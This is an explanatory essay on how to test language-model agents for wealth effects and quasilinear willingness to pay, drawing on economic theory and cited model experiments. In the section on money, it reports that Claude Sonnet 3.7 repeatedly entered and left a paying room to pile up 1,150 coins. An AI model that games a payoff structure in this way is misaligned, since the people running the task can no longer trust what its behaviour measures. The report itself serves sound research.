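# Testing language-model agents for wealth effects and quasilinear willingness to pay

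## Quasilinear preferences, wealth effects and payments between agents

In economics, an agent has quasilinear preferences when the value it places on an outcome adds to the money it holds, so that it will pay the same for the outcome whether it is rich or poor. Economists who design auctions, voting rules and bargaining procedures often assume that participants have such preferences, because a payment can then settle a disagreement no matter who had the money to begin with. The assumption is only roughly true of people. An experimenter can investigate whether it holds for an agent built on a language model, an AI system that produces text and can bargain or buy on someone's behalf, by changing how much money the agent has.

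Suppose two agents, Ada and Ben, share a workshop and must choose whether to open it in the evenings or the mornings. Ada values the evening plan at $4 and the morning plan at $10. Ben values them at $7 and $3. Unless they agree otherwise, the workshop opens in the evenings.

| | Evening plan | Morning plan | Morning plan, and Ada pays Ben $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Ben | 7 | 3 | 8 |
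| Total | 11 | 13 | 13 |

A switch to mornings is worth $6 to Ada and costs Ben $4. If they switch and Ada pays Ben between $4 and $6, both are better off than under the evening plan. This is a side payment, which is money or another divisible good that agents transfer to make an agreement acceptable to all of them. It divides the total of 13 without changing it, because a dollar is worth exactly as much to Ben as to Ada. The default schedule doesn't affect the final plan either. If the workshop were in the mornings by default, Ben would offer at most $4 to move it and Ada would ask for at least $6, so it would stay in the mornings.

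### Willingness to pay and the endowment

Ada's $6 is her willingness to pay (WTP) for the switch: the price at which she is indifferent between buying a good and keeping her money. Write m for her endowment, the money, points or tokens an agent holds before it chooses, and u for her utility, a number that ranks the combinations of outcome and money she could end up with. Her WTP is the price p that solves

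u(good, m − p) = u(no good, m).

Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, define it in the same way for a choice among several alternatives, as the payment at which an agent is indifferent between an alternative at that price and its least preferred alternative for free. In general the solution p moves when m moves. With quasilinear preferences, utility takes the form v(x) + m, where v(x) is the value of outcome x in money, and the equation becomes

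v(good) + m − p = v(no good) + m.

The endowment appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p = v(good) − v(no good). For Ada, p is 10 − 4 = 6, whether her endowment is $30 or $3 million. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed Price Preference*, describe the same cancellation for a shopper who adds the utility of her groceries to the money left over for everything else, so her total budget does not affect her choice. They also warn that a large windfall may change how such a shopper trades groceries against money.

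A wealth effect is a change in WTP caused by a change in the endowment alone. Suppose Ada's utility were her money multiplied by 5 under the morning plan and by 4 under the evening plan. Her WTP for the switch would then solve 5(m − p) = 4m, so p = m/5. With $30 she would pay up to $6, as before. With $10 she would pay only $2, which is less than the $4 Ben needs, so the workshop would stay open in the evenings. She would still prefer mornings and have enough money to pay $4, but the $4 would be worth more to her than the switch. Garratt and Pycia use the standard term, calling a good normal if the most an agent would pay for it rises with the agent's wealth.

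Quasilinearity is a property of an agent's choices, and the utility function v(x) + m is one convenient way to represent them. An agent with utility v(x) − 2p, where p is the price, makes the same choices as an agent with utility v(x)/2 − p. Ma and colleagues write this family of utilities as v − αz, where z is the payment and α is a positive constant. Quasilinearity requires α to stay the same when the endowment changes.

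Some teaching material uses "quasilinear" more loosely. The lecture slides *Revelation Principle; Quasilinear Utility* define quasilinear utility as the value of the outcome minus f(p), where f can be any strictly increasing function of the payment. Suppose f(p) is p squared and two plans have values 9 and 5. The agent will pay $2 for the better plan if the lesser one is free, but only about 83 cents extra if the lesser one costs $2. The agent's wealth does not enter the formula, but the extra amount it will pay depends on the price of the lesser plan, so its utility fails the stricter definition.

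### Transferable utility and the efficient plan

Utility is transferable when a payment from one agent to another raises the receiver's utility by as much as it lowers the giver's. Transferable utility is a property of a group of agents, whereas quasilinearity is a property of each agent's preferences. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, van Damme and Lang (2022) derive transferable utility from quasilinearity by giving each player the utility v(a) + m, where a is the agreement and m is the money the player ends up with. If one player gives the other a unit of money, the giver's utility falls by one and the receiver's rises by one. They also assume that the players are risk neutral, which is a separate condition.

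The agents must also share a currency. *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise* (2019) considers a designer who fines different agents in different currencies. The fines can still induce each agent to report its preferences truthfully, but without a common currency a balanced budget is harder to define and no longer guarantees an efficient result. Two software agents, one paid in dollars and the other in points that nobody will exchange, could both be quasilinear and still have no way to compensate each other.

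Mechanism design, the branch of economics that constructs rules for collective decisions, relies on quasilinearity to compare plans. If every participant is quasilinear in the same money, the designer can add up the values they report and choose the plan with the largest total. That plan is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing, and it stays the same however the money is distributed, as long as nobody runs out.

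The algebra is short. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2020), in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*, work it through for two agents, one of whom causes a nuisance at some level h that the other has to bear. The Coase theorem, after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that the two will bargain their way to the same efficient level of nuisance whichever of them has the legal right to decide. Write φ₁(h) and φ₂(h) for what each gets out of level h, in money. If the victim has the right to be left in peace, he can sell permission for a payment T, and the most the polluter will pay is φ₁(h) − φ₁(0). The victim therefore picks the h that maximises

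φ₂(h) + φ₁(h) − φ₁(0).

If the polluter has the right to carry on, at her own favourite level h*, the victim has to pay her to cut back, and he picks the h that maximises

φ₂(h) + φ₁(h) − φ₁(h*).

The two expressions differ by a constant, so the same h maximises both. Neither agent's wealth appears in them. Deryugina and colleagues list the absence of a wealth effect first among the assumptions behind the result. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) credits Leonid Hurwicz with a proof that the final allocation of a resource is independent of its initial allocation only if preferences are quasilinear.

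Without the assumption, the plan can depend on who is rich. Ada with the multiplied utility is an example. With $30 she keeps the workshop open in the mornings under either default. With $10 she loses the mornings under either default, because she would then accept $2.50 to give them up and Ben would willingly pay that. *Allocation and Distribution* (Bergstrom, 2002) gives an example with a public good, a good that everyone in a group enjoys at once. Two people divide a fixed stock between private consumption and the public good, and one of them cares more about the public good than the other. With a stock of 60, the paper's formula gives an efficient amount of the public good of 36 if the two have equal private consumption, 40 if the person who cares more about the public good gets all the private consumption, and 30 if the other person does. Adding up the two people's values therefore can't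 determine a single efficient amount until someone decides how to divide the private consumption.

Quasilinearity is a slightly stronger condition than this independence requires. *Independence of Allocative Efficiency from Distribution in the Theory of Public Goods* (Cornes and Bergstrom, 1983) shows that, under some regularity conditions, the efficient amount of public goods is independent of the income distribution exactly when each person's utility can take the form A(Y)X + B(Y). Here X is private consumption, Y is the bundle of public goods, and B may differ from person to person while A may not. Individual wealth effects are possible in this class, but they cancel because everyone's WTP responds to money at the same rate, so a transfer raises one person's WTP by as much as it lowers the other's. *Transferable utility and demand functions* (Chiappori and Gugl, 2020) reaches a similar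 condition for transferable utility in a household with many private and public goods. Each member's utility, suitably scaled, must increase linearly with private spending, and the slope must be the same for every member. Chiappori and Gugl see the assumption's main drawback as how alike the members must be. Agents built on different models and working for different people would be unlikely to have identical slopes unless they were all quasilinear in the same money.

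Bergstrom calls the assumption of quasilinear utility "not very realistic" for public goods. It implies that rich towns choose the same public services as poor ones, and that rich residents who face higher tax rates than their neighbours always want fewer services. He writes that the data strongly refute both implications. In *Individual Welfare Analysis*, Feng and Lee (2024) use quasilinear utility to study demand for petrol and food. They call the missing income effect a major limitation and partly address it by letting the parameters of their model differ between income groups. Wealth effects also don't always make agreement harder. Garratt and Pycia argue that quasilinear utility is necessary for a classic result, which says that two traders with private information cannot always trade efficiently, and they study what happens when the good is normal instead.

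### Endowment effects and the ability to pay

Two other things can make an agent's offers look as if they depended on wealth. One is the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more to give up a good than one would pay to get it. The name can be confusing, because "endowment" here refers to owning the good rather than to the agent's stock of money. An agent that would pay $6 for a good and demand $9 to part with it, at every level of money, has an endowment effect but no wealth effect. Deryugina and colleagues list the absence of a wealth effect and the absence of an endowment effect as separate assumptions, the second of which requires agents to behave the same whether or not they hold the right in question.

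A wealth effect and an endowment effect can still produce the same gap between buying and selling prices. Ada with the multiplied utility and $10 would pay $2 to get the mornings and ask $2.50 to give them up. She places no value on ownership itself, but asks more because she is better off when she already has the mornings. The gap is therefore weak evidence of an endowment effect in an agent that also has a wealth effect, whereas a quasilinear agent should have no gap.

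An agent cannot pay more than it has, so its highest offer is the smaller of its WTP and its endowment. The table gives the highest offer for the morning plan from three versions of Ada, the last of whom also has an endowment effect.

| Ada's endowment | $3 | $10 | $30 | $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasilinear | $3 | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Utility multiplied by money | $0.60 | $2 | $6 | $60 |
| Quasilinear in money, with an endowment effect | $3 (asks $9) | $6 (asks $9) | $6 (asks $9) | $6 (asks $9) |

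The quasilinear offers rise from $3 to $6 and then stay at $6. The rise comes from the budget limit, but anyone who compared only the two smallest endowments would mistake it for a wealth effect. This is why the definition of quasilinear preferences requires a constant WTP only at endowments that cover the price.

Economists often model what a good is worth to an agent separately from what the agent can afford. *Mechanism Design With Budget Constraints and a Population of Agents* assumes utility that is linear in money and adds a private budget limit for each agent. In one example, the designer gives each of two agents a sum w and sets the price of the good at 2w. Both can now afford it, but only the agent who values it highly wants to buy. The gift changes what the agents can afford but not how much they value the good.

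Even with quasilinear preferences, a shortage of money can disrupt an agreement much as a wealth effect can. If quasilinear Ada had no money, she could not pay Ben his $4, and they would keep the evening plan, with its lower total of 11. That plan would even count as efficient, since no feasible change would help one of them without hurting the other. Van Damme and Lang describe the general case, in which budgets are limited and some efficient outcomes no longer maximise the sum of utilities, because the player who wants the better plan cannot pay the other to accept it. Feng and Lee note a similar limit in their model, which is effectively no longer quasilinear when income is so low that the consumer keeps nothing for other goods.

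### Whose money a language model is spending

A person in an experiment usually owns the money and can keep what is left of it, but it is unclear whether either is true of a language model. The prompt "you have $500" leaves open whose money it is. It could be the model's own, though it is unclear what ownership means for a system with no bank account. It could belong to a role the model plays, such as a student on a tight budget, in which case a wealth effect in the answers might only show that the model plays the role well. In commercial use, it will often belong to a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent chooses. A firm that gives its purchasing agent $500 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday has not become richer between the two days, and it would be unlikely to want the agent to pay more for the same chair on Tuesday.

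It is also unclear whether the model treats the money as a resource. In v(x) + m, m is money worth keeping. If points expire at the end of the conversation and buy nothing else, an agent has no reason to keep any. It could offer its whole endowment for anything it wants even slightly, and its offers would rise one-for-one with the endowment. Tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, may be different, because an agent that needs them to finish its task has a use for those it does not spend. The model might also ignore the endowment stated in the prompt and give the good's usual shop price. Its answers would then be the same at every endowment, like those of a quasilinear agent, even though it had not weighed the good against the money.

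## Why risk aversion and wealth effects need separate tests

Researchers who measure how language models value money mostly offer them gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tell a model it is playing a choice game and ask it to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (the game's unit of payoff) and a sure amount. They vary the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens and repeat each version 50 times. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ask a model to pick between investment portfolios with different average returns and levels of risk, and estimate a single number for its risk aversion.

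We can't infer wealth effects from these results, even though economists often explain risk aversion by saying that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. A risk-averse agent can have a constant WTP, and a risk-neutral agent can have a WTP that grows in proportion to its endowment.

### Certainty equivalents, curvature, CARA and CRRA

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice between gambles. The agent attaches a utility to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and chooses the gamble with the highest total. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount the agent finds exactly as good. If the agent has endowment m and the gamble adds a random amount X, the certainty equivalent is the c that solves

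u(m + c) = E[u(m + X)],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. A risk-neutral agent's certainty equivalent equals the gamble's expected value, and a risk-averse agent's is lower. The risk premium is the gap between the two, given here as a share of the expected value. An agent that finds $40 exactly as good as a 50% chance of $100 has a risk premium of 20%. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, call this the relative risk premium. Mikaelson and colleagues divide the gap by the spread of the gamble instead.

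Utility curvature is how the value of an extra unit of money changes as the amount grows. The value is constant if utility is linear and falls if utility is concave. The two usual measures, which go back to Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, are

A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w) and R(w) = −w u″(w)/u′(w).

Here w is the agent's total money, u′ is the value of an extra unit, and u″ is the rate at which that value changes with w. A is absolute risk aversion and R is relative risk aversion. For a small gamble, the risk premium in money is roughly A times half the gamble's variance.

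With constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), A is the same at every level of wealth, so an agent's attitude to a fixed gamble does not change with its wealth. The utility function is −exp(−aw), where a is the constant value of A, and linear utility is the limiting case in which a is zero. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) cites the known result that an expected-utility agent must have CARA utility if it prefers more money to less and its choices between gambles do not depend on wealth.

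With constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), R is the same at every level of wealth, so attitudes to gambles over a fixed share of wealth don't change as wealth does. The utility function is ln w when γ is 1 and w^(1−γ)/(1−γ) otherwise, where γ is the constant value of R. A risk-averse CRRA agent minds a gamble over fixed amounts of money less as it gets richer, because its absolute risk aversion, γ/w, falls. *Dynamic Estimates Of The Arrow-Pratt Absolute And Relative Risk Aversion Coefficients* (2022) gives the general rule that the premium for a given gamble rises or falls with wealth as absolute risk aversion does.

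### Four utility functions at three endowments

Suppose an experimenter gives each of four agents an endowment of 100, then 1,000, then 10,000. At each endowment, the experimenter measures the agent's WTP for a good and the agent's certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of winning 100.

The linear agent has utility m without the good and v + m with it. It is quasilinear, so its WTP is v. Its certainty equivalent is the expected value, 50.

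The exponential agent has utility −exp(−am) without the good and −exp(−a(v + m)) with it. Its WTP solves

−exp(−a(v + m − p)) = −exp(−am).

The two sides are equal only if the exponents are, so again p = v. In the equation for the gamble, exp(−am) cancels, leaving exp(−ac) = ½ + ½exp(−100a). With a = 0.01, c is about 38 at every endowment.

With endowment m, the logarithmic agent has utility ln m without the good and v + ln m with it, where v = 0.1. Its WTP, p, satisfies 0.1 + ln(m − p) = ln m. Taking exponentials gives m − p = m·e^(−0.1), so p = m(1 − e^(−0.1)), or about 9.5% of the endowment. For the gamble, the certainty equivalent c makes ln(m + c) equal to the average of ln m and ln(m + 100), so c = √(m(m + 100)) − m.

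The multiplicative agent has utility m without the good and 1.1m with it. It resembles the version of Ada whose utility was a multiple of her money. The agent's WTP solves 1.1(m − p) = m, so p = m/11. If it has the good, its certainty equivalent solves 1.1(m + c) = 1.1(m + 50), so c = 50. Without the good, the 1.1 disappears from both sides and c is still 50.

In the table, v is 10 for the linear and exponential agents. Each cell with three numbers gives the results at endowments of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The certainty equivalents are the same whether or not the agent already has the good.

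| Agent | Utility without the good | Utility with the good | WTP for the good | Certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | m | v + m | 10, 10, 10 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Exponential | −exp(−am) | −exp(−a(v + m)) | 10, 10, 10 | 38, 38, 38 |
| Logarithmic | ln m | 0.1 + ln m | 9.5, 95, 952 | 41.4, 48.8, 49.9 |
| Multiplicative | m | 1.1m | 9.1, 91, 909 | 50, 50, 50 |

A riskless test checks for constant WTP, and a gamble test checks for risk neutrality. The linear agent passes both tests, the logarithmic agent fails both, the exponential agent passes only the riskless test, and the multiplicative agent passes only the gamble test. Because all four combinations occur, the result of one test never determines the result of the other.

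Repeating the gamble at several endowments doesn't solve the problem. The exponential and multiplicative agents both have certainty equivalents that stay the same as the endowment grows, but only the exponential agent has a constant WTP. Nor does a certainty equivalent that changes with the endowment show that there is a wealth effect. A fifth agent, with utility ln m without the good and ln(v + m) with it, has a WTP of v at every endowment, by the same argument as for the exponential agent. Without the good, it makes the same choices between money gambles as the logarithmic agent. But with an endowment of 10,000, it would pay at most 10 for the good, while the logarithmic agent would pay up to 952.

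Auction theorists often use "quasilinear" in a narrower sense that would exclude the exponential agent. *Auction Design without Quasilinear Preferences* (Baisa, 2015) treats risk aversion and wealth effects as separate departures from quasilinearity. The phrase "risk-averse bidder" is also ambiguous, and *Auctions with loss‐averse bidders* describes two ways to model one. The first applies a concave function to the value of the object minus the price, as the exponential agent's utility does. The second adds separate functions of the object and the payment, which is closer to the logarithmic agent. Reporting that a language model is risk averse does not specify which of these it resembles.

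### Why gambles over money leave the price open

The multiplicative agent's WTP can't be inferred from its choices between gambles. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, restate von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. If the agent has the good in every outcome of a gamble, the factor of 1.1 multiplies the utility of every outcome and doesn't affect its choices. But when the agent buys the good, its utility changes from m to 1.1 times the money it has left, so the factor determines how much it is willing to pay.

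An experimenter could also make the good one of the prizes. Suppose the prizes in a coin toss are the good and 100 units of money, and the agent chooses whether to put both on heads or one on each side. The multiplicative agent would put them together, because money is worth more to it when it has the good. The exponential agent would split them to avoid ending up with nothing. The linear and logarithmic agents would both be indifferent, although only the logarithmic agent has a wealth effect, so this gamble doesn't distinguish constant from changing WTP either.

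Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, give a general account of what gambles measure. They imagine a second commodity y that serves as a yardstick for the value of money. They assume that an agent's riskless trades between money and the yardstick follow f(m) + y, where f(m) is the value of m units of money in units of y. They also assume that the amount of y the agent holds does not affect its choices between money gambles. Under expected utility, its utility must then be g(f(m) + y), where g is either linear or a CARA function with a constant α, which they call the pure risk parameter. The agent's absolute risk aversion over money is

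A_u(m) = α f′(m) + A_f(m),

where A_f is the curvature of f. A gamble over money measures only the sum on the right.

At an endowment of 100, the exponential and logarithmic agents both have an absolute risk aversion of 0.01, so their certainty equivalents are close, at 38 and 41.4. The exponential agent's risk aversion comes entirely from its attitude to risk, while the logarithmic agent's comes entirely from the falling value of money, since A_f is 1/m. The multiplicative agent makes the same purchases as a logarithmic agent whose v is ln 1.1, or about 0.095, so its money, measured against the good, also falls in value as the endowment grows. It is still neutral about money gambles because its α is −1, a liking for risk that exactly cancels this effect.

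Alaoui and Penta apply their result to a firm that wants only profit. In their account, the firm can be risk averse as long as its utility is CARA. Economists usually conclude that such a firm must be risk neutral because it values each dollar equally, although many firms buy insurance. A company might want its purchasing agent to be risk averse in this way, avoiding large gambles with the budget while keeping a constant WTP.

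### How the size of the gamble affects the result

A small gamble may not detect risk aversion that comes only from the falling value of additional money. With an endowment of 10,000, the logarithmic agent's risk premium for a 50% chance of 100 is only 0.25%, which an experimenter could easily mistake for neutrality. Its WTP is nevertheless a hundred times what it was at an endowment of 100. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* attributes the underlying result to Arrow, who showed that an expected-utility agent with a smooth utility function will always accept a small enough stake in a favourable bet. The agent is also predicted to be nearly risk-neutral for stakes that are far from tiny. A gamble that grows with the endowment is more informative. For a 50% chance of a prize equal to the endowment, the logarithmic agent's risk premium is about 17% at every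 endowment.

The same work argues that the falling value of wealth does not plausibly explain why people avoid risks of $10, $100 or $1,000. For example, the exponential agent needs a relative risk aversion of about 100 to value a 50% chance of 100 at only 38 with an endowment of 10,000, whereas Alaoui and Penta put the usual estimates for people between 1 and 4. If a language model gave that valuation, the cause would more likely be a dislike of risk, or a failure to take the endowment into account, than a steeply falling value of wealth.

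Some experiments also leave the endowment unstated. The system prompt in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) defines the dollar amounts as changes to the model's wealth but does not give its starting wealth. An agent with linear or exponential utility would not need that figure, but one with logarithmic utility would have to assume it, and its answers would depend on the assumption.

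### The objection that risk aversion is not curvature

Philosophers have long objected to treating risk aversion and the diminishing value of extra money as the same thing. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, retell Bengt Hansson's story about a professional gambler who owns a book he is fond of. He refuses to trade it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk averse. The gambler replies that he is neutral about risk but has almost no use for a second or third copy. John Watkins made the converse point, that someone could value money linearly and still refuse favourable bets because they dislike gambling.

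Which attitude lies behind the utility curve matters even to someone who thinks utility functions only represent choices. The exponential and logarithmic agents respond similarly to a modest gamble at an endowment of 100 but offer very different prices at 10,000. Stefánsson and Bradley answer the same view with three other reasons: people often want to explain choices as well as describe them, policy advice needs utilities that exist independently of the choices it recommends, and a theory of practical reasoning has to distinguish the two attitudes. They concede that their case has little force unless someone can measure utility without first assuming the standard theory of gambles. For an agent that makes payments, a riskless purchase partly meets that condition.

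Risk aversion can also come from how an agent weights probabilities. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, changed the axioms of expected utility so that an agent can be risk averse while valuing money linearly. Suppose such an agent gives a weight of 0.38 to a 50% chance of winning. It values a 50% chance of 100 at 38, as the exponential agent does, but it values a 50% chance of 1,000 at 380, compared with only about 69 for the exponential agent. An experimenter would need gambles of different sizes to tell the two agents apart, and gambles with different odds to learn how an agent weights other probabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues use only even odds and acknowledge that these may not capture the full complexity of a model's attitudes.

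They also write that attitudes to risk and the value of extra units are "conceptually distinct", and that they did not try to separate them. They argue that when a model maximises the expected amount of a good, this is especially strong evidence of risk neutrality if there is no reason to think extra units become more valuable. That conclusion is reasonable for gambles but does not extend to prices, because the multiplicative agent also maximises its expected money.

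Curello and colleagues prove that giving an agent a fallback always makes its choices less risk averse, so observed choices set only a lower bound on its true risk aversion. Suppose the logarithmic agent has 100 and expects its principal to top up any final balance below 150. The gamble now leaves it with 150 or 200, and its certainty equivalent rises from 41 to 73, so it looks risk seeking although its utility function has not changed.

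A model may also misjudge the gamble. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the gamble in 54% of trials where the gamble had the lower expected value, which could reflect a taste for risk or poor arithmetic. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates perception from attitude by relating a model's stated belief about a risk to the decision it then makes. This method helps explain why a model is cautious, but it does not show what the model would pay for a good.

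### The two measurements

An experimenter therefore needs two sets of measurements. The first is the agent's WTP for a good it is certain to receive, at several endowments that all cover the price. This directly tests for a wealth effect. The second is the agent's certainty equivalents for gambles over money, with and without the good, at the same endowments. Some gambles should keep a fixed size and others should grow with the endowment. The gamble results can't replace the first test, but they matter because some payment mechanisms require risk neutrality as well as constant WTP.

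Testing gambles with and without the good also checks the WTP measurements. If WTP is v at every endowment, having the good and m − v in money is as good as having m and no good. An expected-utility agent must then treat gambles identically in the two situations. With v = 10, for example, its certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of gaining 100 should be the same whether it has the good and 90 or has 100 and no good. If a model's WTP is constant but it becomes much more cautious once it has the good, either one of the measurements is wrong or the model is not maximising the expected value of a single utility function.

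## Setting up the test: the good, the money and the endowment

To measure an agent's WTP at several endowments, an experimenter needs a good to sell, money for the agent to pay with and a way of asking for a price. A poor choice of any of these can create a false wealth effect or hide a real one.

### The good

Hotel rooms and gadgets are easy to ask about, but a language model's training data contains many prices for them. A model that repeated a remembered price at every endowment would look quasilinear. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated WTP from the choices of models acting as travel assistants and compared it with human values from the economics literature. The comparison helps interpret the estimates, but the same literature may have been in the models' training data.

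Gadgets can also be resold, so an agent that could resell a phone for $300 should pay up to $300 for it even if it has no use for a phone. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that every tested model gave lower selling prices than buying prices for ordinary consumer goods, the reverse of the endowment effect in people. A test that uses only purchases is therefore safer.

Memory can also produce a false wealth effect. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water in return for an annual tax. They gave the household an income of $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000, and collected ten votes at each of ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000. WTP never fell as income rose in the 69 comparisons they could score. They point out that a model could produce this pattern with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income.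 To make recall less likely, they left out the published name of the survey's water-quality scale.

An hour of somebody's waiting time has no listed price. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models act as assistants that accept or refuse money in return for the user waiting for an appointment, walking to one, going hungry or taking a painful electric shock. For each inconvenience, the researchers offered 100 rewards from €0.10 to €1,000, each about 10% larger than the last, and repeated every offer five times. They defined the price of the inconvenience as the reward that a model accepts half the time.

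| Model | Waiting 60 minutes | Walking 5 km | Waiting 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

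The prompts do not mention the user's wealth, so the results can't show a wealth effect. They do show that answers depend heavily on wording when the good has no familiar price. GPT-4o's price for the wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user asked in the first person. Mixtral's rose from €7.95 to €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor. Most of the models sometimes turned down free money, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and some became suddenly less willing at exactly €10, €100 or €1,000.

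The users in these prompts were imaginary, so nobody actually waited. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between n and 2n items of the same task and then do the version they picked. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and converting Roman numerals), and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. For most tasks, the pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160, with 30 trials per pair and the options in random order. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and the difference was larger for more capable models.

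At least the more capable models will therefore choose to be spared a tedious task. Wang and colleagues did not charge for this, but an experimenter could put a price on the shorter version and make the good bigger by adding items to the longer one.

The experimenter also has to decide who the work is for. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same forced choice but varies who benefits from the task: a user who needs it, a third party, the model itself or nobody. If a user needs the list, a model that pays to skip it is also letting the user down. A list that nobody will read avoids this, but a loyal agent might still refuse to spend its principal's money on its own comfort, whatever the endowment. Its WTP would then be zero for a reason unrelated to how it values money. The good and the unspent money should therefore benefit the same party.

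A hint or a tool call can meet this condition, because the principal gets a better answer and also keeps any unspent money. The experimenter can also measure what the good is worth. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of a tool call by having models answer the same questions with and without the tool. Web search raised the average score of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 0.61 to 0.76 on questions about people, places and other entities. But it lowered the model's factual accuracy on 32% of the questions the model already answered well without it. When the model decided for itself when to search, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.81 for the best possible set of searches.

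A model that buys a search is taking a gamble, so the price it will pay partly reflects its attitude to risk and its beliefs about the tool. A hint removes the gamble if it always gives the right answer to a question the model can never answer alone.

### The money

Dollars have an obvious use, but they are tied to human prices, and it is unclear whose money the model is spending. Invented points have no familiar exchange rate, but they also have no value until the experimenter gives them one.

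Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, used coins that had no stated purpose. Three Claude models explored four rooms of letters about, respectively, topics the model had said it liked, coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. In one condition, the model received 200 coins and the rooms cost 20, 10, 10 and 2 coins to enter. In another, it started with no coins and the rooms paid 2, 10, 10 and 20. Each model had ten sessions per condition.

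When the rooms charged for entry, Claude Opus 4 still read the most letters in its preferred room, an average of 6.0 per session, compared with 4.0 in the cheapest room. When the rooms paid, Claude Sonnet 4 read more of the critical letters (4.6) than of the letters on its preferred topics (2.5). Claude Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the room with the critical letters, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

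Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend coins. Opus 4's willingness to pay 20 coins could therefore reflect a high value on the topics or a low value on the coins. Sonnet 3.7's hoarding suggests that a model may also accumulate coins that have no use. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by giving unspent points a fixed use, such as returning one cent to the user for each point.

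A third option is a budget of tokens, tool calls or computing time that limits what the agent can do later. Such a budget gives the agent a reason to economise, but it can also produce a rational wealth effect, even if the agent's final goal is linear. According to *Paying to Know* (2026), an agent buying information on a budget should choose the most cost-effective item each time and stop when the next one is worth less than its price. Each extra unit of budget therefore buys something less useful than the one before.

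Suppose an agent only wants to answer as many questions correctly as possible. It has ten questions left, and one credit buys a search for one of them. The most useful search adds 1.0 correct answers on average, the next 0.9, and so on down to 0.1. The experimenter then offers a hint on an eleventh question, which would add 0.5 correct answers on average.

| Credits the agent has | 3 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
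|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most whole credits it should pay for the hint | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

With 3 credits, paying one means giving up a search worth 0.8. With 20 credits, ten are spare and the two least useful searches add only 0.3 together, so the agent can pay 12. Its WTP rises because credits become less scarce, even though it values every correct answer equally.

Giving unspent credits a fixed use solves the problem. If each unspent credit is worth the same as 0.1 correct answers, the hint is worth five credits. The agent will pay exactly that at any endowment of 14 credits or more, which is enough to buy the hint and the nine searches worth more than 0.1 correct answers each. Without such a use, the experimenter can still measure how the agent behaves when resources are short, but not how it values money in general.

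### The endowment

The simplest method is to state the endowment in the prompt, as Alexander and Kling did with household income. The experimenter can then change that number alone, but it may not affect the model's answers, or the answers may only imitate those of a person with that endowment.

A model could instead earn its endowment in earlier rounds. This may give it more reason to treat the money as its own, but a model that has earned more has usually also done more work and had a longer conversation. The experimenter can separate these effects from the effect of wealth by giving every copy the same work and setting its pay by lottery. Tagliabue and Dung's two conditions can't isolate the effect of the endowment, because the starting balance dropped from 200 to 0 at the same time as the rooms switched from charging to paying.

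The environment can also enforce the endowment by tracking the balance, deducting each payment and refusing purchases the agent cannot afford. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) handles a budget this way, updating the agent's remaining tool calls and output tokens after every step. The agent then cannot overspend, but the model may still lose track of what it has. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins even though it had plenty left and the system had told it its balance. It helps to state the balance as well as enforce it, and to ask the model how much it has after it chooses.

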